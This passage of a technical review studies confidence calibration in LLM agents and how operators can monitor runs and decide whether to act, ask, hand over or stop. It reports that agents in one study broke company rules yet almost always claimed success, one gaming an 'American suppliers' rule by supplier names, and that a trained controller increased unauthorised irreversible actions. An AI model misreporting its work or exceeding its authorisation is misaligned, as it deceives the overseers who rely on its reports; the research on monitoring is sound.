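| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
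| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The simple baseline beat the trained agent in two of the three environments, probably because successful runs finish early, so a late step usually belongs to a failed run. The last row shows that the trained confidence still contains information beyond how late a step comes, especially on WebShop.

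The exact reward made little difference. On WebShop, six rewards for good confidence gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882, while training on the task alone gave 0.559. Before training, the model's token entropy predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. After training, the entropy score's AUROC was only 0.430 on WebShop and 0.399 on TextWorld, because entropy had become lower on steps that failed than on steps that succeeded.

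Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without a loss of task success. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose by between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.02 for an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format. Most of the gain came from the agent recognising, from the first step, which tasks it tends to fail. It was much less able to tell successful from failing attempts at the same task, which an operator would need to know to stop a run that is going wrong.

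## Testing whether an agent's confidence can be trusted

An operator can test an agent's stated chance of success, or any other confidence score for a run, in five steps:

1. Define success, and choose the steps at which to record a forecast. These are the checkpoints.
2. Collect complete runs without letting the forecasts stop or change any of them.
3. At each checkpoint, measure calibration and discrimination against the run's final outcome.
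4. Compare the results with a baseline that knows only the step number.
5. Estimate the margin of error by resampling whole runs.

The second step matters because if a monitor stops every run below 30% confidence, we can't observe how many of those runs would have succeeded.

The definition of success can't rely on the agent's own report. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave a fictional company's software to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared the final database with the correct result. The agents often broke rules on the harder tasks, yet almost always reported success. One agent had to order only from American suppliers and chose suppliers whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern".

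Ivanov and colleagues blame uneven feedback. The software returned an error when a command was malformed but not when an order broke company policy.

### Calibration at each checkpoint

Lin and colleagues propose a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). They treat every checkpoint as a separate forecast of the run's final outcome, pool the checkpoints from all runs and calculate ECE in the usual way.

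Pooling forecasts from different steps can hide large errors. Suppose 50 of an agent's 100 runs succeed, and the agent states a 45% chance of success at step 10 and again at step 20 if the run is still going. Twenty runs succeed before step 20, and 30 of the remaining 80 (37.5%) succeed later. The agent's forecasts are therefore 5 points too low at step 10 and 7.5 points too high at step 20. But 80 of the 180 pooled forecasts (44.4%) come from successful runs, so the TC-ECE is only 0.006.

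The signed gap reveals such errors. It is the average stated confidence at a checkpoint minus the success rate of the runs that reached it, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Lin and colleagues measured it in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and on HotpotQA, where an agent takes up to six steps to search for answers. In ALFWorld, "early" means steps 1 to 10 and "late" means steps 41 to 50.

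| Agent and test | Early gap | Late gap | TC-ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 | 0.248 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, when a warning would be most useful, although the result for Gemini is based on only 13 late checkpoints. The two Qwen agents went from underconfident early on to overconfident later, a change that TC-ECE doesn't show.

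The ALFWorld gaps probably arise much as they do in the example. The Qwen agent succeeded in 51% of its runs, so its early forecasts must have averaged about 40% or less, while its late ones averaged at least 42%. Its forecasts didn't fall as the easier runs finished and the harder ones continued. By the same reasoning, the Llama agent's average forecast rose by at least 20 points while its remaining runs became less likely to succeed.

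The error was different for confidence in single steps. The Qwen agent's confidence in a step was too low by 0.225 early in ALFWorld runs and by 0.311 late, so an operator can't infer the error in one kind of confidence from the error in the other. At the first wrong step of a run, the Qwen agent's average confidence in its action was 86% and the Llama agent's was 84%. Low average confidence in steps therefore didn't mean that the agents noticed their mistakes.

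Pooling also gives long runs more weight, because they contribute more checkpoints. The Llama agent succeeded in 31.7% of its runs, but only 11.0% of its checkpoints came from successful runs, because failed runs lasted longer. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a version that gives every run equal weight.

The worst ECE at any single step is an unreliable sign of drift, because few runs reach the late steps and ECE tends to be too high in small samples. In simulations of a perfectly calibrated forecaster on the HotpotQA runs, the worst step's ECE was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE. The real agent's ratio was 2.3, which is no evidence of drift, even though the signed gap shows a large drift.

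Recalibration can make the pooled score misleading too. Lin and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces stated confidences with observed success rates without reversing their order. This cut the Qwen agent's TC-ECE on HotpotQA from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

### A baseline that knows only the step number

Failed runs are often the longest, so the step number alone can predict failure. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict success from the step number and tested it on held-out runs.

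| Agent and test | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |

In ALFWorld the step number clearly beat stated confidence on both measures, and the Llama agent's confidence ranked its runs worse than chance. On HotpotQA two-thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so the step number carried little information. The differences there for Qwen2.5-32B were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495, but the stated confidence was much worse calibrated.

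An agent's confidence is useful only if it adds information beyond the step number. One direct check is to compare runs only at the same step, where the step number can't separate them. In Hathidara's ALFWorld tests, a score based on the step number matched or beat every trained agent when pooled over all steps. Over the first three steps, it fell to about 0.50, while the trained agents scored between 0.74 and 0.79.

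Differences between tasks can still inflate that result, and they account for most of the gain from Hathidara's training in ALFWorld. In TextWorld, training also raised AUROC among attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps.

Another useful baseline is to always state the base rate. Recalibrating the Llama agent's confidence brought its TC-ECE below 0.001, but only by turning nearly every forecast into 11%, the success rate across checkpoints. In Hathidara's ALFWorld test, where 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

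### Using the final length of a run

The baseline must not use a run's final length, since a live monitor doesn't have that information. On HotpotQA, 77% of the runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. When Lin and colleagues gave the baseline the final length, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. In ALFWorld, where failed runs tend to use all 50 steps, the same information cut the baseline's Brier score from 0.168 to almost zero for the Qwen agent.

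Agents can't reliably predict how long their own tasks will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to predict how long tasks would take them, and most predictions were too long.

A run's final length also affects measured calibration when researchers describe a checkpoint as a percentage of the run. On HotpotQA, the Qwen agent was 17 points underconfident at step 1, but it appeared overconfident in the first quarter of its runs. The first step of a three-step run is already a third of the way through, so the first quarter included only runs of four or more steps, which failed more often.

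This complicates the results in *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They tested five models on two sets of web-search questions and a set of expert questions, and analysed runs of at least 11 steps. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested was above 0.60, and even at 90% of the way none reached 0.70. A monitor can use the last-step result because it can see when the agent gives its answer, but it can't tell when a run is halfway or 90% of the way through.

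Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, the agent abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 times per run. Confidence in an abandoned search is a poor guide to the next one. Within five steps of the last change, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from below 0.15 to between 0.3 and 0.5, but nobody knows during a run which change will be the last.

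### Resampling whole runs

The Qwen agent's 512 runs in ALFWorld contained about 17,000 checkpoints but only 512 outcomes. Treating the checkpoints as independent would make the margins of error far too small.

The bootstrap avoids this by resampling runs. From 512 runs, we draw 512 at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all. We keep all the checkpoints of each chosen run, recalculate the score, and repeat the process a few thousand times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these scores. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues resampled whole games instead of single runs, since repeated attempts at one game are equally hard.

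Any baseline or recalibration has to be refitted in every resample. On HotpotQA, refitting widened the interval for the step-number baseline's TC-ECE from 0.038–0.083 to 0.025–0.127. The baseline had seemed clearly better calibrated than the agent, but after refitting, the difference could have been zero.

These intervals show how much data a test needs. If half of an agent's runs succeed, 100 runs estimate its success rate to within about 10 percentage points. Splitting those runs by confidence or checkpoint widens the margin for each group. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that even comparing agents' performance on long, specialised tasks takes about five runs per configuration.

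### Coding agents that review their own work

Last-step confidence worked well on search questions but much worse on code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require changes to several files of real software. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another copy, which could read files but not run tests, estimated the chance that the code was correct.

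| Model | Actual success | Predicted before starting | Predicted after finishing | Predicted after looking for bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell good work from bad. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 after finishing and 0.53 to 0.64 before starting, although the margins of error were about ±0.12. A plausible patch may reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have thought about how hard the task was. The results may also differ from those on the search questions because an agent can check an answer against the clues in a question, but could not run the tests that decided whether its code worked.

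The last column comes from a prompt that told the reviewer to find problems before giving an estimate. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out and gave 25%, and the patch failed. Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

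Lowering an overconfident model's estimates improves its calibration, even if the lower estimates contain no new information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for faulty ones, so it barely helped to distinguish them. Platt scaling, a simple recalibration method that fits a logistic curve from stated confidence to actual success, reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

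For the other two models, estimates fell further on faulty patches than on correct ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This suggests that searching for bugs gave the models some useful information, but neither difference was statistically significant. All three models still had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of their own success rate. Claude came closest, with 0.26 against 0.20 for the constant forecast.

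The models didn't consistently favour their own work. In a small test, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

Agreement among the models was weak evidence that their predictions were right. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Much of this agreement reflects how often each model predicted success. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right 38% of the time when they agreed. Out of 100 tasks, wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27, while correct ones rose from about 11 to 17.

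### Newer models

Newer models are still overconfident, but by widely varying amounts. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, was 13 points too confident on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The other two, both small, were 22 to 41 points too confident. All three lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

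On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

In *NIBench* (2026), a test of agents on brain-imaging research, Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 of its judgments of scientific claims and too cautious in 11. In one run, it accepted a claim because 94% of its alternative analyses gave a significant result, although its bootstrap interval included zero. Those analyses all used the same participants, so the model was partly counting the same evidence more than once.

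### Forecasts should not drift predictably

When an agent revises its forecast during a run, probability theory requires its current forecast to equal the average of its possible later forecasts, weighted by their chances. Suppose the office agent gives its run a 60% chance of success just before it searches for a customer. There is a 75% chance that the search will find a single matching record, which would raise the forecast to 72%. Otherwise the forecast will fall to 24%. The weighted average of 72% and 24% is 60%, so the agent's current forecast passes the check.

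If that average were 50%, the agent should already be stating 50%. A sound forecast is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value at the next step always equals its current value. Across many runs, the average change between checkpoints should be close to zero, and nothing the agent knew at the earlier checkpoint should predict the change.

This check has to include runs that have finished. In the earlier example with 100 runs, a sound forecast would average 50% at step 10. At step 20, it would average 37.5% among the 80 runs still going, and 50% across all 100 runs if the 20 finished ones are counted as 100%. Leaving out the finished runs would make the forecast appear to drift downward.

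The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected during coding runs seem to fail the check:

| Model | Average forecast at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Claude's confidence went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low. The drop also gave little indication of which runs would succeed, because average confidence in successful and failed runs never differed by more than 5 points. The check is inexact here because these checkpoints depend on the run's final length.

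A forecast can also move too much without drifting in either direction. The changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome. If a forecast starts at p, its squared changes, including the last one to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. Ten switches between 40% and 60% already add up to 0.4, so an agent that makes that many in a typical run must be overreacting to what it sees.

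A constant forecast of 90% passes both checks until the run ends. If only 35% of runs succeed, the final change from the forecast to the actual result averages −55 points. The martingale check can expose a bad forecast before anyone knows the outcomes, but confirming that a forecast is right requires the outcomes.

### Choosing the highest estimate

An agent often estimates the value of several actions and takes the one with the highest estimate. This favours actions that the agent happens to overrate, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

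Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.70, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about 0.85. With two actions it would average 0.76, and with 100, 0.95.

All the actions in this example are equally good, so choosing among them does no harm. But the agent can go wrong when it compares the chosen action with another option. If asking a person is worth 0.80, the agent will usually act alone, although asking would be better.

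The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average. If true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation s, and errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × s²/(s² + σ²)

When all actions are worth the same, s is zero and every corrected estimate is 0.70. If true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the winning action's raw estimate averages 0.92, but its true value averages only 0.81. The formula halves the raw estimate's distance from 0.70, which brings the average down to 0.81. The formula assumes normal distributions and requires the agent to know m, s and σ.

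Selecting among complete attempts carries the same risk. Suvarna and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task 32 times, then had a model score every attempt and pick the best. On the easier set of tasks, a random attempt passed 42% of the time, and at least one of the 32 passed on 85% of tasks. The attempts Qwen3.5-9B picked passed 54% of the time, and those GLM-5.2 picked passed 65%. On one task from the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. An operator should therefore test calibration separately on the actions or attempts the agent selects, because an agent that is well calibrated across all candidates may not be well calibrated on those it selects.

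### When the agent changes

Calibration describes one agent on one mix of tasks, so a correction may not work after operators replace the model behind the agent, as they often do. In ALFWorld, for example, the Qwen agent's forecasts early in its runs were 0.117 too low. Adding 0.117 would correct them, but keeping that correction after switching to the Llama agent would increase the Llama agent's early overconfidence from 0.301 to about 0.418.

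In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested whether a separate program could predict the outcomes of coding runs by an agent it wasn't trained on. The program reads a run in progress and makes a prediction once its confidence in success or failure reaches 95%. Cao trained it on runs from nine agents and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten agents had been the one left out. The data included 4,989 runs on the same 500 tasks.

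Overall, predictions of success were 2 percentage points too confident, and predictions of failure were 11 points too confident. But GPT-5-mini's predictions of success had an average confidence of 97% and came true 78% of the time.

Differences between agents' success rates explain part of such errors. Suppose the training agents succeed on 75% of tasks (odds of 3 to 1) and the new agent succeeds on 50% (even odds). The standard correction divides the odds of every forecast by 3, so 95% (19 to 1) becomes 86%. This kind of correction reduced the overall error for predictions of failure from 11 points to 4, but GPT-5-mini's error only from 19 points to 14. It also requires the new agent's success rate. Cao took that rate from the final outcomes, which an operator wouldn't yet have.

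Cao then trained the program on eight agents and applied it unchanged to the other two, repeating this for every possible pair. After the correction, the typical difference between the two agents' errors was 2 points for predictions of success and 4 for predictions of failure, so the program did not broadly fail to transfer. Whichever agents were in the training set, large errors persisted for GPT-5-mini's predicted successes (14 points) and Claude Opus 4.6's predicted failures (11 points). Neither error reappeared in a second set of tasks, though the program never predicted success for GPT-5-mini there. A good average across agents is therefore weak evidence about how accurate the program will be for any particular new agent.

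Transfer may be harder when developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Lin and colleagues argue that forecasts calibrated on the teacher could be too optimistic for the student, because the student's mistakes lead it into situations the teacher rarely met and because it may fail in situations the teacher could handle. If a teacher recovers from opening the wrong record 80% of the time and its student only 30%, the forecast of success after the same history should be much lower for the student. They surveyed the field and found no study that had measured this on complete runs by a student.

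## Deciding whether to act, check, ask or stop

An agent's best next step depends on its chance of success, how much success is worth, how much harm a mistake would do and the downsides of the alternatives, so even a perfectly calibrated chance of success isn't enough to decide.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose success is worth 10 to the office agent's operator and a mistake costs L. Asking the customer costs 2 but ensures success, so asking is worth 8. If the agent acts alone and succeeds with probability p, the expected value is 10p − L(1 − p). Acting is better than asking when

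p > 1 − 2/(10 + L)

If the agent emails one customer's details to another, nobody can undo it. With L at 200, the agent should act alone only if p is above 0.9905. Saving an address in the wrong record is easier to correct, so L is only 5 and the threshold drops to 0.867.

Suppose the agent states 99% confidence but succeeds only 90% of the time. For the irreversible action, 99% is just below the threshold. Acting seems to be worth 7.9, so an operator might round the threshold down and let the agent proceed. In fact, acting is worth −11, 19 less than asking. For the reversible action, the same overconfidence does no harm, because acting is still worth 8.5 at a 90% chance of success.

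The person who answers may also be wrong. If their answers lead to success 95% of the time, asking about the irreversible action has an expected value of 9.5 − 10 − 2 = −2.5. Acting without asking has a positive expected value only if p is above 95.2%, so below that the agent should stop.

For a single decision with fixed penalties, the best rule is a threshold on risk. Lin and colleagues trace this result to Chow's work in 1970. They contrast it with learning to defer, in which a system hands a case to an expert only if the expert's expected advantage over the system exceeds the penalty for asking. Such a system keeps even a very uncertain case if the expert would do no better.

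### Equal risk, different responses

Suppose two of the office agent's runs each have an 80% chance of failure. In the first, the agent has opened the wrong record but changed nothing. In the second, it has emailed the customer's details to a stranger. A colleague who takes over could rescue the first run 90% of the time and the second only 10%.

Intervention advantage is the expected value if someone steps in minus the expected value if the agent carries on. Suppose success is worth 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, and a handover subtracts 0.05. Two runs are equally likely to fail if the agent carries on, so carrying on is worth −0.6 in both. Handing over is worth 0.75 in the first run and −0.85 in the second, so its advantage is 1.35 in the first and −0.25 in the second. The best choice is to hand over the first run and stop the second.

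Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They replayed runs to a chosen point, then compared letting the agent carry on, handing over to an expert program, and stopping. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time and stopping 48% of the time.

They then trained two predictors with the same inputs and method, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. Compared with always making the best choice, the average loss was 0.51 with the first and 0.09 with the second.

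Recalibrating one confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the loss stayed at 0.318 after the researchers chose new thresholds. The recalibration method keeps scores in the same order, so it can't separate two runs that share a score but need different responses. Calibration still matters when an operator calculates the threshold from the losses assigned to different outcomes, as in the 99% example.

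In a final test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 replaced the expert program.

| Basis for the decision | Runs handed over | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Predicted value of each choice | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The better controller's average value was only 0.03 higher than that of stopping every run immediately, because a failure subtracted as much value as a success added. The original agents ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Gains were also small on maths and question-answering tasks, where the only intervention was to have the model check its own answer.

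### Why the advantage is hard to estimate

An ordinary log records what happened after the agent's choice, but not what would have happened after a different one. Even with random assignment, comparing two options takes more data than measuring one. Estimating the difference between two success rates near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 200 runs of each option, compared with 100 for a single rate.

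Replaying a run and trying every option supplies the missing outcomes. This roughly doubled the computation in the ALFWorld study, although running only a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the benefit. *RESCUE* (2026) applies the idea to robots by restoring a saved state several times and continuing the run under each possible response. A few lucky repeats could make a hopeless state look recoverable, so the method uses a deliberately low estimate of the success rate.

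Nobody can restore a real customer's inbox after an email has gone out, so *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes intervening at random points within a run and estimating the effects statistically. This requires accepting some unhelpful interventions while collecting the data. The effect of each intervention depends on which others follow.

The estimates can be very noisy. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried each available action from the same points in simulated tool-use tasks. When they repeated this three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points. In ALFWorld, it changed at only 4% of points, mostly where two options were nearly equal.

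A risk predictor's accuracy may also come from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that this can help an operator decide whether to attempt a task or which model to use. It helps much less with deciding when to interrupt a run, which was also the weak point of Hathidara's trained agents.

### Gathering information as an action

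Decision theorists model the choice between acting, checking, asking and stopping as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the agent is likely to observe, and the reward. The agent can't see the state, so it maintains a belief about it and updates that belief as a Bayesian filter does. A search or a question may not change the world, but it is still an action with drawbacks and benefits.

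The benefit of checking or asking is the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision after learning something, minus the expected value of the best decision now. Suppose the office agent has found two matching records and gives the first a 70% chance of being right. Success is worth 10 points and a reversible mistake loses 5. Choosing the first record now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 points. Knowing the right record with certainty would be worth 10, so the value of perfect information is 4.5. This is more than the 2 points lost by asking the customer, so asking is worthwhile.

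The agent could also spend 0.2 on searching old orders, which point to the right record 80% of the time. There is a 62% chance that they point to the first record, which would raise its chance of being right to 90%. Otherwise they point to the second record, which would then have a 63% chance of being right. The agent could act on either result, or ask the customer only if the search points to the second record.

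| Plan | Expected value after costs |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the first record now | 5.50 |
| Search, then act | 6.80 |
| Ask the customer | 8.00 |
| Search, then ask only if the result points to the second record | 8.14 |

The search is most useful as a way to avoid an unnecessary question. Someone who compared only single actions would miss the best plan.

If the old orders were right only 60% of the time, the first record would remain the better choice whatever they showed. Without the option of asking, searching them would be worth nothing, even though it would reduce the agent's uncertainty. The same problem can arise when an agent chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, as *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes. This measure gives models a reason to ask specific questions instead of the generic, safe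 ones they tend to ask, but it also needs a check on whether the answer could change the action.

Lin and colleagues found few uses of POMDPs in research on uncertainty in LLM agents. Classical methods generally assume that the agent has an explicit model of how actions change the world and how observations arise. An LLM agent has no such model, and its own reasoning is another source of error.

### Doubts that would change a car's plan

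In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the value of information to a self-driving car. Onboard software drives the car in real time, and a larger, slower model in a remote data centre can help interpret unfamiliar objects. The system generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each and estimates how much resolving the uncertainty would reduce the planning cost. The researchers call this reduction the expected planning gain.

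Suppose an object in the car's lane has a 90% chance of being an empty carton and a 10% chance of being a rock. Steering round it carries a penalty of 3, driving over a carton carries none, and hitting a rock carries a penalty of 50. Without more information, the car should steer round the object, because driving on has an expected penalty of 5. If the car could identify the object first, it would steer round only a rock, and the expected penalty would fall from 3 to 0.3, a gain of 2.7. Identifying a similar object on the far pavement would have no value for planning, because the car would follow the same path either way.

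In the CARLA driving simulator, the method cut unnecessary requests to the remote model by 50% compared with asking at fixed intervals. The rate of successful navigation rose by more than 6%, and finishing times fell by up to 26.2% in scenes with moving obstacles. But fixed intervals ignore uncertainty, so this comparison doesn't show that planning gain works better than a simple threshold on perception uncertainty. The method also depends on which versions of the scene the system imagines, because if they all omit a pedestrian, the calculated gain from checking for one is zero.

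### Agents that act on their own doubts

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey et al., 2026) tested two ways for an LLM agent to use its stated confidence. In the first, the agent records its confidence and the reasons for its doubts at every step, and rereads them later. In the second, low confidence triggers reflection, in which the agent generates three alternatives that address the stated doubt. The software then picks an action based on both how much the alternatives agree and their stated confidence. If confidence remains low and the agent has been working from a short history, it loads the full record and tries again.

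The researchers used 140 tasks from ALFWorld and 140 from WebShop, a shopping test. Calibration error here compares confidence at the last step with the outcome of the run.

| Method | Success, ALFWorld | Success, WebShop | Calibration error, ALFWorld | Calibration error, WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Majority vote of six samples | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.185 | 0.225 |
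| Remembered doubts | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.109 | 0.185 |
| Reflection | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.205 | 0.209 |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.174 | 0.188 |

Remembering doubts mainly improved calibration, while reflection mainly improved success. In ALFWorld, the combined method completed 20 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed and failed 5 that the ordinary agent had completed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It completed only about seven more tasks than the majority vote, which could be due to chance.

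Reflection spoiled one run in which the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk. Low confidence triggered the reflection, and the agent began to wonder whether the pen was a pencil. It then searched a drawer and ran out of steps. Reflection often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because confidence was already high in successful runs. The researchers also describe "delusional confirmation", in which the agent becomes confident in an invented solution.

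The amount of computation depends strongly on the threshold. In a separate ALFWorld comparison with full histories, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps that triggered reflection from 36% to 77%. Reported model calls roughly doubled, from 1,000 to 2,097, while success rose from 87.9% to 92.1%, or about six more tasks. The call counts are lower than the number of steps, so they presumably leave out the ordinary calls. Raising the threshold to 0.95 added more calls without improving success.

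### Trials of clarification and handover

Liu and colleagues used their branched runs to train a controller that chooses between asking the user, searching, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. They scored each choice by task success, minus penalties for the interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions. The table compares several rules with the best fixed choice.

| Rule | Difference in average score |
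| --- | --- |
| Trained controller | +0.009 |
| Stated confidence, adjusted for costs | +0.002 |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Stated confidence alone | −0.011 |
| Always ask | −0.165 |
| Always make an irreversible change | −0.210 |

When the controller took over whole runs, it overrode the agent at 93% of decisions and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071. When it withdrew after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row, it overrode 23% of decisions and raised the score by 0.034. A likely reason is that the training data showed the effect of one override followed by the agent working alone, not of a long series of overrides.

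Even the limited version increased unauthorised irreversible actions, so its higher score doesn't mean it was safer. A fixed schedule with about as many overrides might have done equally well.

Asking also works only if the agent asks the right question and the user can answer it. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle an ID, and took three turns to get to the sorting order. *Asking What Matters* (2026) says researchers know little about which missing details matter most in software tasks, or whether users can supply them.

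False alarms use up reviewers' time even when a monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs will fail, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It flags 140 runs, including 45 failures and 95 false alarms. If staff can review only 60 flagged runs, chosen at random, they will see about 19 of the 50 failures.

Reviewing flagged runs can still be worthwhile. The rule in *CASEL* (2026) is to make a check if the expected harm it removes exceeds its cost. Suppose a failure causes 20 units of harm, and a review costs 2 units and prevents 80% of failures. Since 32% of flagged runs would fail, reviewing one removes 5.1 units of expected harm, while reviewing an unflagged run removes only 0.1.

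*Learn then Bet* (2026) offers rules that limit how often a monitor intervenes by mistake, but notes that this doesn't guarantee that the intervention will help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* labels test tasks by whether the request lacks necessary details, so evaluators can count both needless and missed questions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring how often people ignore an agent's requests and how long they take to resume their own work.

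These burdens can be large, as KnowNo's frequent requests for help showed. The handover and controller trials described here took place in simulation, so they give little evidence about tired or hurried human reviewers.

### When stepping in does harm

Even an accurate monitor can interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict during a run whether it would fail, and the model reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, normally 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's record. The table gives success rates without intervention and with the best of four versions.

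| Test | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

If a share p of runs would fail, and intervention rescues a share r of those and spoils a share d of the rest, the success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d

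Intervention therefore helps only if the failure rate p is above d/(r + d). For MiniMax, d was about 7.3 times r, so p would have to be above 88%. On HotpotQA, p was 36%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on 50 tasks before deployment. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, 89% of runs failed without intervention, r was 12% and d was 56%. The failure rate was above the 82% threshold, so the pilot correctly predicted an improvement, but it overestimated the size. At the full test's 94% failure rate, the pilot's values of r and d imply a gain of about 8 points, but the best observed gain was 2.8 points.

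Chance also accounts for part of r and d. If an agent succeeded at random on 11% of attempts, a second run with no intervention would appear to rescue 11% of the first run's failures and spoil 89% of its successes. A pilot should therefore also compare two runs without intervention.

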